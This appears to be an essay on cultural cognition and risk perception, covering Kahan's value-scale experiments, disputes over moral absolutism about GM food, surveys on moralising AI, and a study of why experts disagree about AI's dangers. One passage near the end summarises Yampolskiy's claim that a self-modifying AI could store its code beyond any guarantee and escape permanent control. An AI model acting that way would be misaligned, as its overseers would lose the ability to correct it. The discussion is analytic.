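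Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris gave Dake's questionnaire to a representative sample of 1,022 French people and asked about twenty social and environmental risks. The cultural types explained at most 6% of the variance in how dangerous people thought the risks were, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. If a single scale had that correlation, a person one standard deviation above the average would see about half a standard deviation more danger than a person one standard deviation below it. That gap could matter in a referendum, but it would be nearly useless for predicting one person's view. The true relationship could be stronger, because poor scales weaken correlations and questions that an American wrote about American politics may have meant something else in France.

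### Measuring a worldview

Cultural cognition is the tendency to form beliefs about danger that fit the values of one's group. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan presents research on this tendency as a way to rescue Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky's cultural theory of risk by measuring values better and identifying the psychology involved.

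Kahan and his collaborators replaced Dake's separate scales with two continuous ones. The first runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. For example, people say how strongly they agree that society has become too soft and feminine, or that wealth should be distributed more equally. The second runs from individualism to communitarianism, with statements about whether the government interferes too much in everyday life and whether society must meet everyone's basic needs. Each person gets one score per scale, so nobody can be both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. A short version has six statements per scale, three favouring each end, and is about as reliable as the long one.

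Most of the experiments compare people at two opposite corners of the resulting map: hierarchical individualists, who respect rank and dislike government interference, and egalitarian communitarians, who want more equality and collective responsibility. Kahan drops the fatalist because he doubts that fatalism is a way of life at all. In the fatalist's corner, he instead puts the cowboy who resents outsiders telling him how to run his ranch but rules over everyone on it.

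The psychologist Sander van der Linden has criticised this kind of theory as circular. One of Kahan's statements says that government regulation is almost always a waste of time and money. If people who agree with it also reject warnings that would lead to regulation, researchers may have measured the same opinion twice. The objection is strong for statements like that one but weaker for statements about femininity or the traditional family, which don't mention industry or pollution. Researchers can still use the scales to see who disagrees with whom, but they need an experiment to show that values, or something closely tied to them, affect how people handle evidence.

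### Nanotechnology and the trusted professor

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was a good test because about 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. In an experiment with 1,850 people, some received no information and others read a balanced account of its possible risks and benefits. In a statistical model of the results, about 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks when they had received no information. Among those who had read the account, 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians thought so.

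Previous surveys had found that people who knew about nanotechnology liked it, so some observers expected the public to come to like it too. Kahan and his collaborators found a different explanation for this pattern. The people who already knew about nanotechnology were also unusually relaxed about nuclear power, mad cow disease and guns. They were more likely to be hierarchical individualists, who tended both to read about new technology and to approve of it.

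Values also affect whom people see as an expert. In another experiment, Kahan and his collaborators showed people a fictional author's credentials: a doctorate from one elite university, a professorship at another, and membership of the US National Academy of Sciences. They then showed an excerpt from his book on climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns. Some people read an excerpt in which he called the risk high, and others read one in which he called it low. People were far more likely to consider the author knowledgeable and trustworthy when his position suited their values.

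The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, reversed the usual sides, with hierarchical individualists more worried about it. Hierarchists associated the vaccine with premarital sex, and individualists disliked proposals to make it compulsory. In a sample of 1,500 Americans, balanced arguments widened the split over the vaccine's safety. The split widened further when each argument came from the kind of expert people expected to make it. It narrowed when people heard the unwelcome argument from an expert who seemed to share their values and the welcome one from an expert who did not.

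### Could prior beliefs explain the results?

Kahan attributes these results to identity-protective cognition. A person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but he may lose friends over it, so he unconsciously favours evidence that keeps him in good standing with his group.

Some of the results don't need this explanation. Suppose two women each think a professor is 80% likely to be reliable. Both assume that reliable professors are right nine times out of ten, and unreliable ones half the time. The first woman is 95% sure that engineers can bury nuclear waste safely, and the second is 95% sure that they can't. If the professor says that burial is unsafe, then by the laws of probability the first woman should lower her trust in him to about 53%, and the second should raise hers to about 87%. If he says that it is safe, these figures are swapped. Either way,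 the women end up disagreeing about the professor, although neither has tried to protect anything.

Their different starting beliefs may still have come from their values, or from the people around them, but the calculation undermines the inference that they must be reasoning badly now. Different starting beliefs explain the nanotechnology case less easily, because most participants had no opinion of nanotechnology, though they may have applied their opinions about new technologies in general.

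In Kahan's study of 1,540 Americans, the split between cultural groups over climate change was widest among people with the best science and math skills. This seemed to rule out the explanation that people disagree because they misunderstand the science, since those who understood more of it should then have disagreed less.

An experiment on "motivated numeracy" gave people a table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, the table listed how many patients' rashes had improved or worsened with and without a new skin cream. The task is easy to get wrong because it requires comparing rates, not counts. For example, if 225 of 300 people who used the cream improved, and 100 of 120 who didn't use it, the cream can seem to help even though the improvement rate was 75% with it and 83% without it. Fewer than half of the participants gave the right answer, and people who were good with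 numbers did better whatever their politics.

In the other version, the table showed whether crime had risen or fallen in cities with and without a new gun control law. Liberals who were good with numbers did well when the correct answer was that gun control had reduced crime, and conservatives who were good with numbers did well when the correct answer was that gun control had increased it. When the correct answer was unwelcome, skill with numbers helped liberals very little and conservatives not at all.

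Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success. Some researchers found that people interpret figures more accurately when they welcome the conclusion, but did not find that this bias grows with skill with numbers, which was the striking part of the original result. Prior beliefs could also explain some of the pattern. Someone whose answer conflicts with what they already believe has reason to check the calculation again, and may then reject the answer.

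### A different remedy for climate change

*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, an experiment by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, avoids part of this problem by varying something that shouldn't affect whether the climate science is sound. The researchers recruited about 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in England. Each person first read one of three news stories. In the first, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. In the second, they called for more investment in geoengineering, which means altering the environment on a huge scale to offset warming, for example by spraying clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. The third was about who should pay for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, compiled from real ones, which warned that the planned limits on carbon dioxide would not prevent disaster.

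Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed less about the soundness of the climate study if they had read about geoengineering than if they had read about stricter limits. Hierarchical individualists who read about geoengineering rated the study 0.17 higher on a standardised scale than those who read about limits, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. The stories were assigned at random, so the groups that read different stories should have started with similar beliefs about the climate, and those beliefs can't easily explain the result. A participant might still have reasoned that scientists who recommend a foolish policy are poor judges of a study.

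The effect was modest. People who had read about geoengineering were about as divided as those who had read about traffic lights. In the American sample, only the story about stricter limits made the division worse. The stories did not significantly change the gap between the cultural groups over how dangerous climate change is.

Researchers also disagree about how the public responds to hearing that scientists agree. In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017) take Kahan's position to predict that such messages will divide people further. They reject this prediction, citing a large replication of their own work. They also cite American data showing that awareness of the scientific consensus and belief in human-caused warming rose together over six years, while liberals and conservatives came to disagree less about whether a consensus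 exists. People can still respond to evidence even when their values influence how they take it in.

### Most technologies never divide people

People usually don't divide over new technologies, although someone who read only these experiments would expect them to divide over every one. Kahan and colleagues call polarised risks exceptional, even "pathological", and note that power lines, mobile phones and the side effects of antibiotics have not split the public along cultural lines. *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus* (2016) faults earlier theories for combining gut feeling with group loyalty in a way that predicted more controversies than there are. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, argues that only a few issues have become badges of membership in competing groups.

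When an issue hasn't become a marker of group identity, people who understand more science are more likely to agree with scientists about it, whatever their cultural group. This is true of artificial sweeteners and the measles vaccine. It is also true of GM food in the United States, though probably not in Europe, where GM food had become a fight over farming and foreign companies. The maize is the same in both places, so its biology can't explain the difference.

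A risk can also become divisive over time. Global warming did not divide Americans much in the early 1990s, and the HPV vaccine apparently became contentious after a series of missteps by its manufacturer. Researchers still know little about why some risks become markers of group identity, or how to reverse the process. Until they know more, a person's values are a poor predictor of her view of a technology on which her group has not yet taken a position.

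### Sincere beliefs and neglected hazards

If values shape what people believe, a hazard claim that fits the speaker's values is often not a disguised value objection. An egalitarian who distrusts the chemical industry might oppose a factory because he thinks it will poison the river. His distrust may have made him believe this too easily. But if he would drop his opposition on learning that the river was safe, then he objects to the poison, and his values have affected only his estimate of how likely it is. His hazard claim is a disguised value objection only if he would still oppose the factory after learning that the river was safe.

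An observer can't tell sincere concern about a hazard from a pretext until the evidence changes, and even then a sincere person may not change his mind. The Cultural Cognition Project holds that culture comes "prior to fact", in the sense that people rely on their group to recognise which evidence is valid. For example, a man who says a river is polluted may reject a test that finds the water clean because he can't see it as a good test, so his persistence doesn't show that he never cared about the river.

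There is some evidence that people's factual beliefs affect their judgments. In a study of how people judge cases of self-defence, Kahan and the legal scholar Donald Braman found that values influenced verdicts by shaping what people thought had happened. In other experiments, people who had first affirmed something they valued about themselves considered unwelcome evidence more openly, and their policy preferences moved closer to those of their opponents. These findings do not show that every belief about danger works this way, but they count against the view that such beliefs only serve to justify positions people already hold.

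The same psychology also makes people miss real hazards. White men in America tend to see less danger in many things than women and minorities do. In a study of 1,800 Americans that Kahan describes, the gaps over environmental risks came from the extreme scepticism of white men with hierarchical values. Kahan's explanation is that their standing depends most on the industries in question. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians both misjudged what most scientists thought when reports from the National Academy of Sciences contradicted the position that suited their group. If a warning appeals to egalitarians, or a reassurance appeals to individualists, an observer can infer something about the audience but still needs other evidence to judge the hazard.

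### Should governments treat such beliefs as values or as errors?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a democracy should respond to its citizens' values but not to their blunders. He thinks that public fears of technology mostly come from mental shortcuts, such as judging an accident likely because a vivid example comes to mind. He therefore wants officials to give a large role to expert cost-benefit analysis, which uses science to estimate the size of a risk and values avoiding it by what people would pay.

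Kahan, Slovic and others replied that this distinction does not hold if people's beliefs about danger express their view of a good society. On their account, an expert who overrules a fear of nuclear power is overruling a value. They also thought that people who learned of their errors would mostly keep their policy preferences, because the values behind those preferences would remain. The Cultural Cognition Project goes further, calling cultural cognition an integral part of human rationality rather than a bias. Nobody can check every scientific claim personally, and people generally do well by trusting those around them.

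A belief that a chemical causes cancer can be false, whatever values it expresses. Kahan and Slovic later conceded that they had overstated their position if they seemed to want governments to respect every culturally grounded belief, however mistaken.

Political philosophers who have examined the dispute propose that governments should respond to the preferences citizens would have if they believed the facts, a standard that neither side fully meets. Sunstein's method is a poor guide to those preferences. It infers what safety is worth to people from the extra wages they accept for dangerous jobs, or from surveys that ask them to name a price. The same mental shortcuts can distort those answers, and analysts often discard the responses of people who refuse to put a price on a public good. Where the science is uncertain, experts also have no special authority to choose among the conclusions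 that the evidence allows.

Kahan's argument is no stronger, in the philosophers' view. If people would change their minds on learning the facts, there is little reason to base policy on their present preference. If they wouldn't, their reasons need examining. Hierarchical individualists who accepted that a factory's emissions were severely harming people's health and still opposed any limits would seem indifferent to the victims. Egalitarians who accepted that the emissions were harmless and still wanted to restrict them would seem to want to punish industry.

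This suspicion fits disputes about pollution better than it fits others, because harm is the main justification for limiting pollution. Someone who accepts that GM maize is safe may still want to restrict it to protect small farms or a familiar landscape, and neither reason is shameful. But she has to defend the restriction on those grounds, against farmers who want to plant the maize.

Some philosophers favour structured deliberation, in which people with opposed values examine the evidence together and then say what they want. This is slow, and a few dozen citizens can't represent everyone who didn't attend. But it lets participants decide what they want after hearing the facts, so economists don't have to guess their preferences from their wages.

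## Is public fear of AI a judgement of risk or a moral conviction?

Most Americans who oppose a given use of AI say they would still oppose it even if it proved safe and beneficial. Psychologists call this consequence insensitivity. If these people mean it, their objection is about values, and evidence about safety won't change it. This finding is from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues that circulated in 2026. Moralisation is the process by which a preference becomes a conviction about right and wrong. The researchers looked for signs of it in news headlines, in surveys, and in what people do when AI would help them.

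### Headlines, surveys and a grading task

In the first of their four studies, the researchers measured moral language in almost 70,000 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained about as much of it as those about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, and the amount surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Headlines show what editors chose to print, which may differ from what their readers thought. Moral words are also ambiguous, since a headline about a chatbot that harmed a teenager may simply be reporting a hazard.

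The second and third studies surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. The researchers tested opponents for consequence insensitivity and two other signs of moral conviction: quantity insensitivity (thinking that a little of something is as wrong as a lot) and universalism (thinking that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved). Most opponents showed all three signs. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered four uses, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth use.

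"Most opponents" can still be a small part of the public. If 44% of people oppose a use of AI and most of them would oppose it whatever the consequences, these absolute opponents make up between 22% and 44% of the population. For a use that only 6% oppose, they make up between 3% and 6%.

The researchers also asked whether attitudes to different uses of AI have a common source. They fitted structural equation models, which explain the correlations among many answers by a few unmeasured variables. A model with a single such variable fitted best. Someone who morally opposes AI art is therefore more likely to morally oppose AI legal tools, even though the two can do different kinds of harm. The researchers concluded that people have a general moral sentiment about AI and don't weigh the risks and benefits of each use separately.

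That conclusion goes further than the result. People who fear balconies tend to fear ladders and cliffs too, so a single variable might describe their answers well, yet nearly all of them fear the cliff most. The range from 6% to 44% suggests that people distinguish between uses of AI in the same way. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), a representative sample of Americans judged a hundred applications, and their ratings ranged from fully acceptable to highly unacceptable. Five perceived qualities explained over 90% of the variation in the average ratings: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. The first two are what a regulator would ask about, and the other three sound more like value objections. (As with Slovic's early studies, averages make the fit look better than it would be for individuals.)

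A single variable also needn't be moral. Someone who believes that AI makes too many mistakes, or that the companies selling it lie about its safety, has a reason to oppose nearly every use of it.

When the researchers asked people to explain their views, those who moralised AI mostly gave practical reasons. They may have been rationalising, but people with mixed motives would also answer this way, such as those who think that AI companions are degrading and that they make lonely people lonelier. Respondents who have to justify themselves to a stranger also have an incentive to mention a harm that everyone opposes.

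For the fourth study, the researchers returned to participants from two of the surveys, one after 75 days and the other after 573. According to another version of the paper, they gave participants a grading task in which using AI could benefit them. For each standard deviation higher that people scored on moralisation, they used AI 42% less.

This is the best evidence that the survey answers meant something, because people acted on them long afterwards and gave up a benefit. It doesn't establish why they did so. People who distrust AI's accuracy, or have never got used to it, would also avoid it, and they may also have scored high on moralisation in the earlier survey. Co-author Michael Inzlicht goes further in Heterodox Academy's talk announcement, *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), which states that moralisation makes a person ignore evidence. The study can't settle that causal claim,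 because the researchers measured how much people used AI, not how they responded to evidence about it, and couldn't assign people at random to moralise.

### Do people mean what they say about modified food?

Psychologists had already argued for a decade about the same kind of survey question, which comes from research on "protected values", those that people refuse to trade for money or other benefits. Respondents say whether a practice "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks", as quoted in *Repugnance and consequence-insensitivity (in connection to opposition to genetically-engineered food)* (2025).

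*Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) surveyed a representative sample of Americans and found that 64% opposed genetic modification of food. Of these opponents, 71%, or 45% of the whole sample, said they would oppose it whatever the consequences. The paper calls them absolutists. They were more easily disgusted than other people, both in general and by the thought of eating modified food. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025), a later survey of 1,599 people, found that even higher proportions of opponents were insensitive to consequences, with 81% in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France.

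Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, argued that people who say they would oppose genetically modified food no matter how great its benefits care about harm after all. To answer the survey question, they have to imagine modified food with great benefits and small risks, but they believe such food is dangerous and useless, and many don't accept that such a world is possible. Gray and Schein compared the question to asking whether child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, but their objection is that it harms children.

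Gray and Schein also reanalysed the original data. The more dangerous people thought genetically modified food was, the more they wanted to regulate it. This relationship was stronger among absolutists than among other people, which would be surprising if absolutists didn't care about consequences. They calculated that, among absolutists, perceived risk accounted for over thirty times as much of the variation in support for regulation as disgust did.

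Inbar, Scott and Rozin replied that the critics had misunderstood absolutism. They argued that an absolutist refuses to trade a practice against its benefits, and may also think it harmful. Most people are absolutists about child prostitution in this sense. They also rejected Gray and Schein's calculation, because its method works only when the predictors are unrelated, and people who find modified food disgusting also tend to find it risky. Using a method that allows for this overlap, they found that perceived risk explained about 30% of the variation in the full sample and disgust about 8%. Perceived risk was still the better predictor, but only by a factor of about four.

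Their most important reply was that people who already object to a technology may come to believe it is dangerous, and that those with the strongest convictions may work hardest to make their factual beliefs fit those convictions. In that case, perceived risk would predict opposition especially well among absolutists, just as the critics had found. Both sides agree that perceived risk and opposition are correlated, but they disagree about the cause. A single survey can't settle this because it measures both at the same time.

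In *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (2020), Royzman and colleagues reported five new studies of how people understood the question. Most apparent absolutists had misunderstood it or couldn't validly answer it, or both. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who couldn't validly answer, the proportion of absolutists fell almost to zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which modified food was safe and useful, a majority were willing to welcome it in that world.

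This is strong evidence that the original question overstates absolutism, though the true level is probably higher than "almost zero". Someone who can't set aside her belief that modified food is harmful may be confused by the hypothetical, or her conviction may be too strong for her to entertain it. Screening removes both kinds of people. Participants who have just been helped to imagine a benign world may also feel some pressure to approve of it.

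The 2025 survey is a partial answer to this. Consequence-insensitive opponents thought the issue more important than other opponents did, and they were less willing to eat modified food and more willing to campaign against it. The question therefore identifies a real difference between people. But someone who thought the food exceptionally dangerous would behave the same way, so the difference could still be one of perceived risk.

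*Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023), a German study, gave three absolutist statements to 484 opponents of genetically modified crops and the reverse statements to 152 supporters. One of the supporters' statements was that modified crops should be allowed however great the risks and however small the benefits. On average, opponents agreed with 2.29 of their three statements and supporters with 1.42. Opponents were also somewhat more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save five in the trolley problem, a standard test of whether people judge acts by their results.

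The supporters' score is hard to take literally. It was about the same among people who only leaned towards supporting modified crops (1.44) as among strong supporters (1.43, from just fourteen people), and people who mildly favour a technology are unlikely to want it no matter how dangerous it is. Many were probably expressing general approval, or agreeing with whatever statement they were shown. If so, some of the opponents' agreement has the same explanation. But the opponents' score also rose with the strength of their opposition, from 1.97 to 2.65, as we would expect if their agreement reflected real conviction.

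### What this means for AI

The AI survey used the same three signs of conviction, so its figures probably overstate absolute opposition too. Some respondents who said that nothing would change their minds may have been expressing a firm belief that AI will never be safe, which is a hazard claim.

The problem should be worse for some uses than for others. People can easily imagine a computer-generated painting that hurts nobody, so a person who would still ban it is probably objecting to something other than physical danger, though she may be thinking of illustrators' incomes. Legal software that never makes a serious error is much harder to imagine, particularly if the assurance comes from the company selling it. Repeating the studies by Royzman and colleagues for each use would help to separate judgements of risk from moral convictions. A researcher could describe how an AI system had performed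 over ten years, ask participants whether they believed the description, and then ask whether they would allow the system.

Quantity insensitivity needs similar caution. Two murders are worse than one, and a person who says the number doesn't matter is usually stressing how wrong murder is. Her answer is evidence of strong feeling, but it doesn't show that she would refuse a policy that halved the number of murders.

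Even if we take the results at face value, they cover only everyday products. A person may find AI art contemptible on principle but fear that people will lose control of advanced AI because of what she has read about computer science. We could infer little about the source of that fear from her answers about art.

*No, psychologists haven't shown that GMO opponents don't care about evidence* (2016), a blog post about the original food study, objects that refusing to trade something away is different from ignoring evidence. For example, a juror who would never convict a defendant she believed innocent, whatever the benefit to public order, may still examine the evidence of guilt carefully.

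### Can absolute opposition be reasonable?

Readers of the AI research asked its authors whether moralising was always a mistake. Inzlicht answered that people should moralise as little as possible, and that any moral views they do hold should respond to data about consequences. His example was homosexuality, which majorities in many societies have condemned as an abomination. If their morality ignores consequences, nobody has a way to talk them out of that view. But absolute convictions have also served people well. An abolitionist didn't need to know how ending slavery would affect the price of cotton, and would have been a worse person for letting that decide the matter.

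In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that refusing to bargain over AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and how moralisation works.

The answer depends on what the person objects to. "No machine should sentence anyone to prison" is a rule about a particular act. Its defender can explain that a prisoner is owed a decision by someone who can be held responsible for it, and greater accuracy wouldn't meet that objection. "AI is wrong" has to cover a spam filter, a tumour detector and a chatbot that poses as a girlfriend, and it is difficult to name a wrong common to all three. Training systems on other people's work without permission is a serious complaint, but it applies only to some systems, and a company could remedy it by asking and paying. An opponent who would then accept AI was not opposed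 to it regardless of the facts. That a single variable underlies people's attitudes is a little awkward for absolute opponents, because a principle that condemned some uses would normally allow others.

In an earlier essay, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello worried that people with moral objections were leaving the debate. One reader replied that AI developers had caused this by never offering critics a discussion worth joining. When people raise a moral question and keep getting answers to a smaller one, they may conclude that only moral condemnation will be heard. Another reader pointed out that the studies don't compare the difficulty of keeping critics in the debate with that of getting companies to put responsibility before profit, which could be the bigger obstacle.

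She agreed that the essay was more speculative than a research paper, but argued that before companies can be made to comply with regulation, somebody must ask the right questions, do the research and draft the rules. She didn't want critics to give up their convictions, and noted that people with strong political views are often the best informed and the quickest to correct the other side's errors. AI companies have far more money and lobbyists than their critics, and can easily dismiss an inaccurate complaint. Accuracy therefore matters even for people with an absolute objection. Someone who would reject AI art even if it used no electricity still needs the right figure when discussing its electricity use.

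People who object on moral grounds can still be open to argument. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) reported in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* that opposition to modified food responded specifically to arguments that addressed the moral objection. Opponents who seem to ignore evidence may have been given evidence that didn't address their objection.

### Worldview and party

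If fear of AI mainly signalled group membership, it should divide people in the way cultural cognition divides them over climate change. Research from before ChatGPT found some influence of this kind. *What Governs Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers studying for a computer science degree, which asked about six uses of AI. Individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology all helped predict people's attitudes. The benefits people expected affected whether they approved of using AI but not how they wanted it governed, so someone can evidently think a system useful and still want strict rules for it.

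In five survey experiments, Castelo and Ward (2021, *Conservatism Predicts Aversion to Consequential Artificial Intelligence*) found that conservatives trusted AI less and felt less comfortable with it, which they attributed to conservatives seeing AI as riskier. This differs from Kahan's experiments, in which hierarchical individualists, who in America are mostly on the right, were the calmest about new technology.

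By 2025 the difference between the parties had disappeared, at least on the general question. The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats Now Equally Concerned about AI in Daily Life* (2025) reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. But 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. That gap may have had as much to do with who was president as with AI.

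Equal concern among Republicans and Democrats suggests that most people hadn't yet taken their view of AI from their party, which makes it harder to dismiss that view as a sign of group loyalty. But it doesn't show that the concern is about risk. A Republican who thinks chatbots corrupt children and a Democrat who thinks they exploit artists would both tell a pollster they were concerned.

### Experts and everyone else

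The gap between the public and people who work on AI is much wider. In *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew reported that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. But in both groups, a little under 60% worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far.

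Experts and the public disagree about AI partly because they make different forecasts and partly because they weigh risks and benefits differently. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner and colleagues, first released in 2024) surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, in areas from health care to warfare. Experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. The researchers estimated that perceived risk influenced the public's overall judgement half as much as perceived benefit did, and the experts' judgement a third as much.

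Suppose an expert and a member of the public agree that some use of AI scores 4 for benefit and 9 for risk. The member of the public subtracts half of 9 from 4 and gets −0.5, a slightly unfavourable verdict. The expert subtracts a third of 9 and gets +1, a favourable one. (The scores are invented, and real people don't do this sum.) They are like Asha and Ben, who shared an estimate of the danger but had different action thresholds. When their risk scores do differ, more information about how the system works could bring the scores closer together, but it wouldn't settle how much a point of risk ought to count.

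The same result makes it unlikely that the public mostly ignores consequences, because people judged AI more favourably the more benefits they saw in it. A minority who oppose AI regardless of its consequences could still be hidden in the average.

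## Do experts who disagree about AI's dangers disagree about values?

Judging by the reasons they give, experts who disagree about AI's dangers mostly disagree about what AI will do and what its effects will be, and less often about what matters. The most detailed evidence comes from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, on which scientists and technology executives talk for two or three hours at a time. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests had said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026 and find the steps in their reasoning where optimists and pessimists disagreed.

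### Taking podcast arguments apart

The researchers sorted premises into the same five kinds that the sentence about data centres wasting water relied on. These were facts (no complex program has ever stayed free of bugs), forecasts (superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, will arrive gradually), causal beliefs (a personal AI assistant would block another AI's attempts to manipulate its owner), definitions (untestable claims aren't science) and values, which the researchers call evaluative premises (human company is better than a machine's).

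Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately summarised each guest's views on AI, then extracted the guest's conclusions about its risks and effects, along with the premises behind each. If an argument had a gap, they added the missing premise, assuming the guest meant to be coherent. For each task, a third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checked their answers against the source and made the final decision. This process produced 1,943 conclusions, about three quarters of which needed at least one added premise.

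The models then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, although many of the speakers had never debated each other. For each pair, they checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for divergences, or points where claims in the two arguments are incompatible. A divergence is a root if it would remain even after the speakers had settled their other differences. For example, if two engineers disagree about whether a bridge will hold only because they disagree about how much steel is in it, their disagreement about the steel is the root.

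The table shows each kind's average share of roots, with its share of all the premises in the two arguments in brackets. If divergences occurred at random, the two shares would be roughly equal.

| Kind of root | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) |

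Guests often talked about current facts but seldom disagreed over them. On existential risk, the danger that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently cripple it, two thirds of the roots of disagreement were causal beliefs or forecasts. On jobs, nearly half were forecasts, mostly about whether AI will create new work as earlier machines did. In both debates, values divided the speakers less often than chance would predict. Optimists and pessimists on the same topic also used a similar mix of premises, so the study does not support the idea that one side argues from evidence and the other from values.

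The results for AI companionship were somewhat different. Causal beliefs were again the most common root of disagreement, at 42.3%, but evaluative disagreements made up 33.4% of all divergences (roots and others together), compared with 25.6% of premises. People also disagreed about definitions slightly more often than expected. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare. An abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree*, which covered only existential risk and jobs, reported no significant disagreement about moral values on either topic.

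### Three pairs of speakers

The computer scientist Yann LeCun told Fridman that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so developers can build a system as smart as a cat, add guardrails, and work upwards. He compares this to turbojets, which engineers made safe over decades without first discovering a general principle of safety. He also expects many groups to build AI, so if one system goes rogue, people can use the others against it.

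Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. A system that can modify itself could also store some of its code elsewhere, where no guarantee would cover it. After an existential catastrophe, there would be no chance to try again.

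The models identified seven disagreements between the two men, three of which were root disagreements. One is a forecast about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. Another is a causal question about whether well-behaved systems could stop a rogue one before the damage was irreversible. The third, classed as factual, is about whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second try. In the models' analysis, the other four, including whether guardrails are reliable, would disappear if the two men agreed about the pace of progress.

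That decision is doubtful. Yampolskiy's point about self-modifying software doesn't depend on how quickly the software became clever, so he and LeCun would probably still disagree about guardrails.

None of the seven divergences is about values, and both men regard human extinction as unacceptable. But they may differ in how much safety they demand. LeCun calls the risks manageable, while Yampolskiy says that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. These statements are compatible, and an aircraft engineer would accept both about turbojets. As Rudner argued, how much assurance to require is an ethical question. Even this difference might stem from a factual disagreement, since Yampolskiy wants a guarantee because he thinks a failure would be final, and LeCun might want one too if he agreed.

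The researchers' companionship example is much closer to a pure disagreement about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman objected that real human interaction is preferable, but he didn't dispute her measurements. All their differences were about values, so better data on loneliness would not answer his objection.

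OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate some jobs. They disagreed about two causal questions, whether the gains would be widely shared and whether displaced workers would recover without government help. They also disagreed about two questions of value, whether the change was desirable on balance and whether it called for urgent action even if it benefited people on average. Half of their root disagreements were therefore about values, which is unusual, since the share in the jobs debate as a whole is only 6.7%.

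### How far the podcast study can be trusted

Two doctoral students checked the extracted arguments against summaries of thirty speakers' views, and both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but models also wrote the summaries, and the students' check didn't cover the later steps, in which the models classified divergences and labeled some as roots.

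Speakers often leave their values unstated, and the models inferred 42.5% of the evaluative premises. Koçak and colleagues note that the method therefore doesn't treat unstated values as agreement. But it can recover only the values that an argument depends on. A warning about extinction depends on the premise that extinction is bad, which nearly everyone accepts. If the speaker is really moved by a belief that technology executives have too much power, nothing in the warning would lead the models to infer it. The same applies to an optimist who mainly wants his shares to rise. Koçak and colleagues say that they analyse expressed reasoning, which may differ from the reasoning that produced an opinion.

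The way the researchers sorted the arguments also favours disagreements about facts, forecasts and causes. The models compared people who were optimistic about a risk with people who were pessimistic about it, and these groups are likely to disagree about how large the risk is. Asha and Ben, who both put the chance of harm at 5% but disagreed about whether to restrict AI, might both have been classed as pessimists, in which case the models would never have compared them.

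Values can also matter more often than low percentages suggest. In the debate about existential risk, the average share of evaluative roots was 11.1%. If every evaluative root came with exactly one other root, about 22% of the pairs would have disagreed about a value, and settling the other root would not have ended any of those disagreements.

Fridman's podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts. He chose them, and his interest in science and technology presumably steered the conversations towards mechanisms and predictions. Interviews with trade unionists and novelists on the same topics might produce different proportions.

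### Eight weeks of argument

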